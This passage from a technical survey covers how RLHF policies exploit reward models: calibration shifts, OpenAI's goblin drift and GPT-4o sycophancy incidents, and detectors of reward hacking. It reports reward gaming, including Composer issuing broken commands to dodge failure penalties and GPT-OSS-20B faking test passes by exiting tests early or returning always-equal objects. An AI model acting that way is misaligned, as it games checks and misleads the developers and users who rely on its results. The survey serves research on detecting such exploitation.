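Rising accuracy seems to explain this. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its calibration error equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding the published calibration error and accuracy gives its average confidence. For the Llama model on school mathematics problems with written reasoning, average confidence was 98.5% before RLHF and 99.6% after. Accuracy rose from 54.8% to 73.9%, so calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.26 even though the model had become slightly more confident. The same sum rises in all 24 comparisons,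 by at most 2.3 percentage points, so RLHF appears to have raised stated confidence slightly in every comparison, often by less than it raised accuracy.

The prompts in those runs didn't include a request for a confidence score, so the reward model had few chances to reward one. In a second version, a quarter of the single-turn training prompts included that request. For Llama, calibration error was then higher than before RLHF in 9 of 12 comparisons, up from 3 of 12. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, implied average confidence without written reasoning was 87% before RLHF, 89% after the ordinary version and 99% after the second. This looks much more like exploitation, because confidence jumped once the reward model was scoring responses that stated it, and accuracy did not rise to match. The Mistral model, trained against a different reward model, changed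 much less.

Retraining the reward model to favor high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones reduced Llama's calibration error on the same mathematics problems to 0.19. Accuracy rose slightly, to 77.0%.

A number out of ten is an unusual way to hedge, and the evidence on ordinary prose partly points the other way. In the example about South Africa's president, the preferred answer was the more hedged one. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models favor vague claims more than people do, and they suggest that raters penalize vague claims less because such claims are harder to prove wrong. A policy could therefore learn to sound confident while making less specific claims. Developers should measure the two kinds of hedging separately, by asking for a confidence score on questions with known answers and by counting words such as "may" and "generally" in ordinary replies.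 A fall in either kind is bad only if the answers don't become correspondingly more reliable.

### The first words of a response

In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) measured where in a response reinforcement learning changed a model's predictions. They compared two base models, which had no instruction training, with versions trained by reinforcement learning on a rule-based reward for correct answers. When each base model and its trained version were given the same prompt and partial answer, their next-token probabilities differed most at the first two tokens of the response. After that, their predictions mostly matched.

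Olmo-3-7B, an open model, solved 42% of the MATH500 problems without a forced opening and 78% when researchers made its answers begin with a period, a blank line and the word "Okay". The version trained with reinforcement learning solved 75%. In the researchers' own training runs, reinforcement learning raised the probability of the favored opening from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo and from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen3-14B. "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic long-reasoning examples in the data from the later part of Olmo's original training, so starting with that word leads the model to produce similar text.

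A score averaged over all tokens can easily miss such a change. If we count only whether the opening appears, moving from 0.14 to 0.65 adds about 0.68 to the KL divergence, which is less than 0.001 per token over a 1,000-token answer. The text that follows is still very different. In Olmo, forcing the opening was enough to lengthen the average response from 4,800 tokens to 6,700.

Wang and colleagues studied mathematics and code with a rule-based reward, and preference training may distribute its changes differently. Chat answers often open with a stock phrase, however, and GPT-4 chose the version with an affirmative tone in 89% of the pairs that Zhang and colleagues built. Tabulating the most common first few words at each checkpoint, on the same prompts, takes almost no computation and could reveal a change of style before the averages do.

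## Case reports: style drift in deployed ChatGPT models

OpenAI has published accounts of two style changes that got past its tests and reached ChatGPT's users. In one, the models kept bringing up goblins. In the other, a model flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. Both accounts describe what happened in commercial training with several reward signals, though neither is an experiment.

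### Goblins

The first clear signs came in November 2025, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). Users had complained that the new GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, and OpenAI was checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%.

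The earlier increase didn't look especially alarming at the time. Mentions of the creatures jumped more with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found that they were concentrated in one part of the traffic. ChatGPT let users pick a personality, which added a *system prompt*, a set of instructions placed before the user's message. The prompt for the Nerdy personality instructed the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions.

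Based on those two percentages, goblins appeared about 78 times as often per response with the Nerdy personality as without it. OpenAI gave no absolute rates, so it's unclear how often an ordinary user saw one. The playful instructions explain part of the difference. But goblin mentions also seemed to increase from release to release, which made OpenAI suspect the training.

### Comparing outputs within one task

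OpenAI's researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same task that contained neither word. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited.

The comparison has to stay within a task. For example, suppose half of all outputs answer a fantasy question and half answer a physics question.

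| Task | Outputs with goblins | Mean reward with goblins | Mean reward without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fantasy | 50% | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Physics | 2% | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The reward adds 0.1 for goblins on each task. Pooled over both tasks, outputs with goblins still average less than outputs without them (0.32 versus 0.53), because most goblins appear on the task with low rewards.

The within-task gap is also what matters for training. By the covariance formula derived earlier, if a share $p$ of the responses to one prompt contain a goblin, optimization raises that share at the rate

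$$\mathrm{Cov}(\text{goblin}, r) = p(1-p)\,\big(\bar r_{\text{goblin}} - \bar r_{\text{other}}\big)$$

where the two barred terms are the mean rewards with and without goblins. With the same gap of 0.1, goblins increase about 13 times faster from a starting share of 50% than from 2%. A rare word therefore gains ground slowly at first, which may be part of the reason the habit was easy to dismiss in November.

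OpenAI did not publish the number of datasets or the size of the uplift. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 positive, and coin flips would produce a result at least that favorable to goblins about 1% of the time. A more serious problem is that outputs with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and the playfulness may have raised their reward. Deleting the goblins and scoring the answers again would separate the effect of the goblins from that of the playfulness, but OpenAI describes no such test.

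### The spread to ordinary prompts

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but when its researchers tracked mentions of goblins during training, the rate rose by nearly the same proportion with and without that prompt. For example, if the share of responses mentioning goblins had risen from 1% to 4% with the prompt, it might have risen from 0.01% to 0.04% without it. The same network generates both kinds of response, and an update that raised the log-odds of the word equally everywhere would produce this pattern.

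The spread of goblins to ordinary conversations was a side effect of the Nerdy reward given in other conversations. It isn't exploitation as defined earlier, because the policy received no Nerdy reward for mentioning a goblin in an ordinary conversation. Searching ordinary conversations for suspiciously high rewards would probably not have found the spread.

The habit could also spread through training data. Developers often use text that a model wrote during reinforcement learning as supervised fine-tuning data, sometimes for the next model. If that text mentions goblins, the next model starts out more likely to mention them, and its outputs may enter the data too. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also appeared too often, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never launched with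 the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did without that personality.

This loop could also cause some response scores to miss the drift. If the next reference policy already mentions goblins, the KL penalty won't discourage them, and a score based on samples from that policy will rate them as normal. A developer would need to keep an older reference to see the change.

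OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal that favored goblins and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so as a stopgap OpenAI instructed the model in Codex never to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. OpenAI does not report training the same model without the Nerdy reward as a control. The evidence that this reward was the cause comes from the audit and the timing. It is decent evidence, but it doesn't show how much of the spread came from reused text.

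Outsiders had trouble reproducing the problem. *Goblin Mode 24 Hours Later* describes a test of five GPT models, with and without the Codex instructions. A question about fantasy and adventure produced two goblin mentions in 100 responses, and GPT-5.5, asked 25 times for a creature starting with G, never answered "goblin". The tester took this as evidence against RLHF as the cause. But one-word answers can't contain metaphors, and the samples were small. If a model mentions goblins in one of every 200 responses, a sample of 20 will contain no goblins about 90% of the time.

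### What the system prompt revealed

System prompts were essential to finding the source, because sorting responses by them showed where the goblins were concentrated. Sorting also helps distinguish a change in a model from a change in traffic. If the Nerdy personality's share of traffic had doubled to 5%, goblin mentions across ChatGPT would have risen by about 66% even if no model had changed. The 175% increase was measured on live traffic rather than fixed prompts, so some of it may come from changes in what users chose or asked for.

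A prompt-only novelty score might have flagged the Nerdy prompt as rare, along with every other rare persona, but it would have missed the style's spread to ordinary questions.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of spread in small models. They generated answers to everyday requests, making every answer mention goblins, then fine-tuned models on them under one system prompt and tested the models under that prompt and others. When the training prompt was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit stayed mostly confined to that prompt, where the goblin rate was 62 percentage points higher than the average under the others. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely. Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under the others.

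Earlier training made a large difference. In another experiment, the researchers first trained a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, then trained it to do the same under a persona prompt.

| Goblin training | Rate under the persona prompt | Average rate under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| No system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| No system prompt, then persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

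Much of the 68.0% is left over from the first stage, but persona training still added about 22 points under other prompts when it came second. It added almost nothing when it came alone. This could help explain why OpenAI's goblins spread, if reused outputs had already put them into the model's general training. This explanation is tentative because Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned small models on examples, while OpenAI trained much larger ones with rewards.

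They also found that the distance between prompts, measured before training, predicts how much a behavior spreads. They compared a model's internal state under each system prompt with its state under the default one. The further apart the two were, the more a behavior stayed confined to its training prompt, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B across four behaviors. The behaviors most likely to spread were therefore learned under ordinary-looking prompts, which a novelty alarm is least likely to flag.

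The proposed remedy penalizes the model when its responses under the default prompt depart from its original ones, while it learns to mention goblins under "You are a helpful assistant". For Qwen3-4B, the penalty cut the rate of goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, and the rate under the training prompt rose slightly, to 61.0%.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

OpenAI had a case with higher stakes a year before the goblin report. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the model said the idea "has potential", according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries's New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI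 Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025).

OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of the model's answers, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

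A hypothetical example shows how a new signal can reverse a policy's incentives. Suppose the primary reward is 0.5 lower for a flattering answer than for a frank one, while the reward from user ratings is 0.8 higher. With the primary reward alone and $\beta$ at 0.1, the idealized policy's odds of flattery fall by a factor of about 150 relative to the reference model. With the same prompts and a weight of 0.5 on each signal, the combined reward is 0.15 higher for flattery, and its odds rise by a factor of 4.5 relative to the reference model.

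OpenAI's offline evaluations, which score a model's answers on prepared datasets, generally looked good, but none of the ones used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. In A/B tests, the small share of users given the new version seemed to like it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back daily.

Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some worried more about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel before the release to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, people who talked to the model noticed something the metrics had missed. OpenAI launched it anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

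Users complained immediately. OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night and started a full rollback on Monday, April 28, which took about a day. The version it restored, from late March, also had problems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the last couple of updates had made the model too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count the restored version among them. Comparing the update with the previous release would therefore have understated how far the model had drifted.

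It's harder to say whether this was exploitation. The update was an improvement if judged by which answers users preferred in an A/B test, but a failure by OpenAI's written principles, which discourage sycophancy. The thumbs-up signal may have recorded users' immediate reactions quite accurately, and the error was to treat those reactions as a measure of what was good for them. The cause is also less certain than in the goblin case, because OpenAI changed several things at once and calls its explanation an early assessment.

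According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored GPT-5's responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward. On a fixed set of messages, the sycophancy score was 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early tests on live traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. These gains could be partly inflated if OpenAI used similar graders for training and testing, since a policy can learn a grader's quirks.

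### Reports from other companies

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has described a comparable case in its coding model, Composer. The company trains Composer on users' reactions and can release a new version every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains that part of the reward depended on the edits the model made to a user's code. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because code it didn't write couldn't lower its reward. The share of responses with edits would have dropped steeply if Cursor's engineers hadn't noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

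A count of edits can show that the policy has changed, but judging whether a question was sensible or evasive requires reading the request to see if it was vague enough to need one. Jackson and colleagues also found that Composer had learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the training system discarded those examples instead of penalizing them.

The evidence from xAI, the developer of Grok, is thinner. For Grok 4.1, xAI used reinforcement learning to optimize style and personality, with other AI models supplying the reward. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) includes a sycophancy measure, on which lower is better. Gizmodo reported scores from the card of 0.19 and 0.23 for the two versions of Grok 4.1, up from 0.07 for the previous model. The increase is consistent with personality training making the model more sycophantic, but other changes between the models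 could also explain it.

### What response scores might have caught

OpenAI's reports on goblins and GPT-4o include no test of a novelty score, so any claim about how one would have performed is inference. "Goblin" is one word in a long answer, so it might barely change an embedding of the whole answer. Counting words on the same prompts would probably have worked better. GPT-4o's tone changed more broadly, so a prompt-conditional score might well have detected the change. But OpenAI already knew the style had changed, because changing the personality was one of its aims. It lacked a measure of whether this particular change was harmful.

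*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a later paper from OpenAI, tests a method for estimating before release how often a new model will misbehave in real use. For kinds of misbehavior whose frequency changed by at least half, the estimates were more accurate than the previous model's production rates in 8 of 11 cases. The increase in goblin mentions was large enough to fall in that range, but predicting it would still have required someone to think of counting them.

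Published cases are also a biased sample. Companies choose what to disclose, and both ChatGPT episodes were obvious enough that users complained or joked about them. A gradual increase in hedging or a slightly more confident tone might never prompt an investigation, so we can't tell from these reports how common style drift is.

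## Detection tests: do response scores find the reward model's errors?

A response score can detect policy drift without showing where the reward model is wrong. To test whether a score finds those errors, researchers need an independent standard of quality, such as a gold reward model, an answer key or a judge. They can then check whether the proxy reward model is less reliable on the responses the score flags. The most direct test so far used a conditional score and found a real but modest difference in reliability.

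### Tokens that are too rare in the preference data

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds its score into the reward model. Developers normally make a reward model by taking a language model and replacing the part that predicts the next token with one that outputs a reward. Dai and colleagues kept both parts and trained them together on the preference data. The same network therefore outputs a reward for a response and an estimate, $q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, of how likely each of its tokens would be in that data.

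In their theory, a response is *unsupported* if it contains even one token with $q = 0$. Taken literally, this would flag nothing, because a neural network gives every token at least a tiny probability. In practice they set the cutoff at 0.0001, so a response is unsupported when

$$\min_t\; q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \le 0.0001$$

The score is conditional because $q$ depends on the prompt and on everything written so far. Suppose $q$ assigns these probabilities to the first token of an answer to the Peru question: 0.6 for "Lima", 0.01 for a bullet and 0.00001 for a party emoji. An answer that opens with the emoji is unsupported, however ordinary the rest of it is. An opening bullet is likely enough to pass, so the five-bullet answer passes if its other tokens do too, although the reward model may still overrate it.

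The researchers trained a gold model with 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and used it to relabel 30,000 comparisons for the proxy. They then trained Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, against the proxy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They paired each response from the run with the starting model's response to the same prompt and checked whether the proxy and gold models preferred the same one. The table gives their results for three runs. The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming equal numbers of supported and unsupported pairs.

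| Run | Agreement, supported | Agreement, unsupported | AUROC for finding the proxy's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.91% | 58.10% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 71.56% | 62.25% | 0.55 |
| 3 | 74.81% | 59.01% | 0.59 |

The proxy did about as well on supported responses as on its ordinary test set. It did badly on unsupported responses, and their share grew as training went on. But the flag is a weak detector of individual errors. Even in the first run, which has the widest gap, it would catch 63% of the wrong rankings and also flag 43% of the correct ones.

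Length may account for part of the gap. If every token has a 0.1% chance of falling below the cutoff, a 100-token response has a 10% chance of being unsupported and a 400-token response has a 33% chance. Under ordinary PPO, responses grew to nearly the length limit, so the unsupported group probably contained more long responses. If the proxy scores long responses too highly, it would do worse on that group even if rare tokens don't cause errors. Comparing responses of similar length would separate the two explanations.

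### Training with the conditional score

Dai and colleagues also used the score during training, in a method they call behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO). PPO relies on a value function, which estimates the eventual reward from a partly written response. BSPO changes how that estimate is learned. With $s$ for the prompt and the text so far, $a$ for the next token and $s'$ for the text with that token added, the update is

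$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \begin{cases} r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\big[Q(s',a')\big] & \text{if } q(a \mid s) > 0 \\ Q_{\min} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The first line is the usual rule: a token's value is its immediate reward plus the expected value of what follows, discounted by $\gamma$. The second gives every unsupported token the lowest possible value. The experiments used −15 as the value right after such a token. If a partial answer has an estimated value of 2, then in the simplest version of the calculation, a supported token that raises the estimate to 2.3 gets an advantage of 0.3, while an unsupported token gets −17, even if the proxy would have scored the finished answer highly.

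The researchers prove that the penalty does not change the values of supported tokens for a policy that uses only those tokens. A KL penalty also lowers the reward of good responses that differ from the reference policy's. The researchers also prove that repeated updates lead to the supported policy that is best according to the proxy, so the theorem does not rule out supported responses that the proxy overrates.

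With proxy reward models of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, both the proxy reward and the gold reward kept rising during BSPO training. Most of the alternatives overoptimized, including ensembles of four reward models. BSPO also kept improving at KL divergences where policies trained with a KL penalty were already losing gold reward.

A further run replaced the synthetic gold model. Dai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on UltraFeedback's original labels and had GPT-4o judge the results. These are the win rates against the starting model:

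| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Lowest reward from an ensemble | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

These results are better evidence that the penalty helps than that the score detects the reward model's errors. The policy sampled its training responses at a temperature of 1.2, which makes rare tokens more common than usual. Discouraging those tokens could improve the text even where the reward model makes no mistake about them.

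### A joint score from the reward model's last layer

The distance score that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2024 as a cheap alternative to ensembles uses one embedding, $e(x,y)$, for the prompt and response together. It comes from the reward model's last layer, and the score is

$$U(x,y) = b\,\sqrt{e(x,y)^{\top} M^{-1} e(x,y)}, \qquad M = \lambda I + \sum_{i} e_i e_i^{\top}$$

where the sum runs over every chosen and rejected response in the preference data, $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps $M$ invertible, and $b$ sets the scale. In a direction where the squares of the training embeddings add up to 400, a new component of 2 contributes $2/\sqrt{400} = 0.1$. Where they add up to only 4, it contributes 1. The formula resembles the Mahalanobis distance, but it measures from zero instead of from the mean, and the scores shrink as training data accumulates.

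Zhang and colleagues ran a synthetic test with a gold reward model of 13 billion parameters and a proxy reward model and policy of 7 billion each. They saved the policy's responses every ten PPO steps, on Anthropic's conversations and on summaries of Reddit posts. The score rose as the gap between proxy and gold reward widened. It tracked the gap better than disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models did, and that disagreement did not rise steadily on the summaries.

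The researchers plot these results against training steps and against the size of the gap. Both the score and the gap grew during training, so they were almost bound to be related. A count of training steps would also rise with the gap. A harder test would be to compare responses from the same checkpoint, ideally to the same prompt, and check whether those with higher scores were the ones the proxy overrated.

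Their training method, AdvPO, does not penalize each response separately. It considers all the final-layer weights that are plausible given the preference data, and trains the policy against whichever are worst for it on average. It also compares the policy's responses with a set of reasonably good reference responses. If $g$ is the difference between the average embeddings of the two sets, the total penalty works out to

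$$b\,\sqrt{g^{\top} M^{-1} g}$$

Both averages use the same prompts, so subtracting one from the other tends to cancel the prompt information that remains in a score for a single pair. But the penalty reflects only a shift in the average. If half the responses moved in one direction and half moved equally far in the opposite direction, $g$ and the penalty would both be zero.

Zhang and colleagues combined GPT-4's verdicts with human labels to evaluate policies trained on real human preferences, because GPT-4's choices depended too much on the order of the responses. The remaining percentages are ties.

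| Comparison | Conversations, win and loss | Summaries, win and loss |
|---|---|---|
| Distance penalty on each response, against PPO | 33.5%, 27.0% | 50%, 30% |
| Distance penalty on each response, against ensemble penalty | 39.5%, 31.0% | 64%, 26% |
| AdvPO, against PPO | 31.0%, 20.0% | 75%, 18% |
| AdvPO, against PPO with reference responses | 35.5%, 25.0% | 55%, 39% |
| AdvPO, against AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5%, 30.5% | 74%, 17% |

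The first row isolates the distance score best, because the method there only adds a penalty on each response to PPO. Its advantage on conversations is small. The percentages for conversations come in half-point steps, which is consistent with 200 comparisons. With that many, chance alone would produce a lead this large about a quarter of the time. Much of AdvPO's far larger lead on summaries comes from the reference responses, since the lead fell from 57 points to 16 when PPO got them too.

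### A pooled score in a compressed space

Miao and colleagues have the most extensive evidence that exploitation looks unusual, from four language models and fifteen datasets. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses the prompt and response into a vector and computes the reward from that vector alone. Training aims for a vector that predicts the rater's choice while keeping as little other information as possible. With $X$ for the text, $S$ for the vector and $Y$ for the choice, it maximizes

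$$I(S;Y) - \beta\, I(X;S \mid Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reveals about another, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the compression. The score is then the Mahalanobis distance from the supervised model's responses to all prompts together, which makes it pooled.

Compression should help because a policy can raise its reward only by moving the vector, and in a large embedding irrelevant features can hide that movement. Suppose exploiting responses lie four standard deviations from the mean in one direction and are ordinary in all the others. The Mahalanobis distance then detects them with an AUROC of about 0.95 if there are 10 independent dimensions, but only about 0.60 if there are 1,000. This fits Miao and colleagues' finding that outliers in a standard reward model did not reliably correspond to exploitation. It also means that a developer can't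 add the score to an existing reward model and expect the same result.

The labels also favor the method. GPT-4 decided which responses were exploiting the reward model, using a list of common signs: excessive caution, answers that miss the question, and wordy or repetitive text. Such responses tend to differ from the supervised model's answers, so a distance score has a good chance of finding them. If the reward model overrated a fluent, confident and wrong answer of ordinary length, GPT-4 would probably have labeled it normal because it shows none of these signs, and a low distance would have counted as a success. The criteria also leave out the reward, so a repetitive answer could count as exploitation even if the reward model had scored it poorly.

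Two processing steps further improve the score when Miao and colleagues use it as an alarm. Before counting outliers, they remove extreme values to make the data closer to a normal distribution. They also apply a transformation that preserves local structure and, they report, makes exploiting responses easier to distinguish. Their choice of distance also mattered in a test with one model and dataset. Supervised, normal and exploiting responses overlapped heavily under Euclidean distance, and cosine distance put nearly all of them close to zero.

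The training results don't depend on those labels, though GPT-4 was again the judge. Adding the distance penalty to InfoRM helped most on prompts that test whether a model avoids harm, where Miao and colleagues still saw some exploitation. For Llama 2, the version with the penalty won 39.2% of comparisons on these prompts and lost 16.3%. On requests for help, where they saw no remaining exploitation, it won 28.2% and lost 24.2%.

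Compared with a KL penalty on the same reward model, the pattern reversed:

| Model | Requests for help, win and loss against KL | Harm-avoidance prompts, win and loss against KL |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 57.0%, 13.0% | 30.0%, 24.2% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 62.4%, 16.8% | 32.0%, 26.0% |
| Mistral, 7B | 50.7%, 15.9% | 33.3%, 27.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 51.2%, 17.0% | 31.6%, 27.5% |

The distance penalty beat the KL penalty by the widest margin where there was the least exploitation to detect. Miao and colleagues attribute the advantage to flexibility, since their penalty lets the policy change its wording as long as the compressed vector stays in the usual region. That flexibility is a good reason to use the penalty, but it is not the same as finding the reward model's errors.

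### Overlap between rewards

A reward model can also estimate its own uncertainty without comparing texts. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, trained one to output a normal distribution, with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, for each response. Their measure of uncertainty is the average overlap between this distribution and those of other responses. If $d$ is the gap between two responses' mean rewards and $v$ is the sum of their variances, the overlap is

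$$e^{-d^2/4v}\,\sqrt{2\sigma_1\sigma_2/v}$$

which is 1 if the distributions are identical and close to 0 if they are far apart. During RLHF, the comparison set consists of the policy's own most recent responses.

In one test, the researchers reversed some of the preference labels. Uncertainty rose until half the labels were reversed and then fell, which makes sense because a dataset with nearly all its labels reversed is consistent again. In a second test, uncertainty was higher on mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese than on ordinary English chat. An ensemble and another uncertainty-aware reward model showed neither pattern. But the second test is weak evidence about policy drift, because changing the subject or language changes the prompts as well as the responses.

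The formula is also awkward for a monitor because it can penalize a new trick for raising reward less than an ordinary answer. Suppose recent responses have rewards with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A new response with the same distribution has an overlap of 1, the maximum uncertainty. If the policy finds a trick that raises the mean to 3, the overlap falls to 0.32 and the penalty shrinks. Once most recent responses use the trick, they overlap with one another and the penalty rises, but it is then about the same for all of them, so it doesn't discourage the trick in particular.

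Even so, the policy that Sun and colleagues trained with this penalty improved for longer and reached a higher peak win rate than a policy trained with a standard reward model. The standard policy's win rate peaked around step 600 and then declined. A penalty can apparently improve a training run without being good at detecting the errors that matter.

### Closer to the data, with more damage

*Pessimism's Paradox* is the main evidence against distance scores. The researchers first trained three copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with DPO at increasing values of $\beta$, the strength of the pull toward the reference policy. They then trained each copy further on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, using the average reward from three smaller models. The answer key supplied the true reward.

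| $\beta$ in DPO | Distance from the reward model's data | Disagreement in the ensemble | Measured damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | about 0.175 | 1.80 | 31.1 |
| 1.000 | in between | 2.03 | 43.0 |
| 2.379 | about 0.163 | 2.09 | 145.8 |

The policy that started closest to the reward model's training data ended with nearly five times as much measured damage as the one that started furthest away. If this result held up, a low distance would be a reason for concern rather than reassurance.

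There are good reasons to doubt this. Three conditions fall into a predicted order by luck one time in six, so an exact test of the ranking can't produce the *p*-value below 0.05 that the paper reports. The reward models were trained on UltraFeedback's general chat, which contains little mathematics, but all three policies were trained further on mathematics problems. The distances also cover a narrow range, from 0.163 to 0.175. The researchers measured distance before the further training began, so they never tested whether the responses that exploited the reward resembled the reward models' training data.

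The damage figures have a more basic problem. The paper divides each reward by its starting value and subtracts the true reward from the proxy:

$$G(t) = \frac{\hat r(t)}{|\hat r(0)|} - \frac{g(t)}{|g(0)|}$$

Damage is the area under this curve where it is above zero. But the gap was mostly negative, so the proxy had grown less than the true reward relative to where each started. The paper instead interprets a negative gap as a sign that the proxy overestimated performance.

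In the run with the lowest $\beta$, the gap fell as low as −3 million. To avoid dividing by zero, the paper adds a constant of about 0.0000001 to the starting value. If the first evaluation happened to include no correct answers and a later one had 36% correct, the formula would give roughly −3 million. Negative values add nothing to the damage, so swings like that could make this run's figure of 31.1 too low, in which case the perfect ordering may be an artifact.

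The strength of the KL penalty in the second stage also depended on $\beta$, so the three runs differed in more than their starting points. The results also do not clearly support the paper's proposed mechanism, that strong penalties make a policy less varied and therefore easier to misdirect. The variety of next-token choices was nearly the same in all three policies, and the most conservative one became slightly more varied during the second stage. It remains plausible that familiar responses can be exploited, but the paper gives little evidence of how often this happens.

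### Detectors trained on examples of exploitation

A novelty score flags anything unusual. If a developer already knows what kind of exploitation to expect, a detector trained on labeled examples may work much better. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) trained such a detector before the model had started to misbehave.

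The researchers used a programming environment with flawed automatic tests. For example, a model could pass by ending the test process early or by returning an object that compares as equal to any answer. The starting model, GPT-OSS-20B, almost never exploited these flaws, but after 360 steps of reinforcement learning it did so often. For the detector's training texts, the researchers had a separate language model write solutions in which it used an exploit, considered one but rejected it, or solved the problem honestly without considering one. They ran these texts through the starting model, trained the detector on that model's internal activity, and then froze the detector.

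They then tested the detector on 553 responses from the later model. Its token-level AUROC was 0.995. The detector flagged a response if at least 20 tokens scored above 0.7. It found every response that the rules labeled as an exploit, with 14 false positives. Ten of those 14 contained passages that a language model judge had marked as exploit-related, such as a plan to cheat in a response that ended before giving any code.

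This is far better than any result for a novelty score, but the task was easier in two ways. The researchers left ambiguous tokens out of the token-level test, including passages where the model only considered an exploit. They also knew the exploits in advance and could define them with fixed rules. A reward model's tendency to overrate apologies or bold type has no such definition, and nobody may know about it before the run starts. Novelty scores are still useful for unanticipated problems, so a trained detector could look for known exploits while a response score finds candidates for new ones.

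### The missing head-to-head test

We can't tell from these studies which kind of score is best, because they tested the scores in different ways. Dai and colleagues counted wrong rankings, Zhang and colleagues measured the gap between two rewards, and Miao and colleagues relied on GPT-4's labels. The studies also used different policies, reward models and prompts. We found no published study that compares prompt-only, pooled and conditional scores on the same RLHF run.

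The nearest precedent comes from offline reinforcement learning. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) adds random noise to an action, then uses a diffusion model to reconstruct the original action from the noisy one and the state. A large reconstruction error marks the action as unfamiliar in that state. A second model does the same for states alone. In RLHF, the first model's error would correspond to a response score conditioned on the prompt, and the second's to a prompt-only score.

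A comparable test for language models would start with an ordinary overoptimization experiment. The developer trains a proxy reward model on labels from a gold model, runs RLHF with fixed prompts, and saves ten checkpoints. Each checkpoint generates four answers to each of 1,000 new prompts of the same kind, which gives 40,000 responses. Every score has to use the same network and the same reference data, so that the scores differ only in the comparison set.

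The target should be the error that affects training, which is the error relative to other answers to the same prompt. After rescaling the proxy to match the gold model on the reference policy's answers, it is

$$\Delta(x,y) = \big[\hat r(x,y) - g(x,y)\big] - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\big[\hat r(x,y_j) - g(x,y_j)\big]$$

where $y_1, \dots, y_k$ are the reference policy's answers to the same prompt. The subtraction removes any error that the proxy makes equally on all of them. A response could count as overrated if its $\Delta$ is higher than that of 95% of fresh answers from the reference policy.

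Three comparisons would then show what each score can do. The entries are predictions from the theory, expressed as AUROCs.

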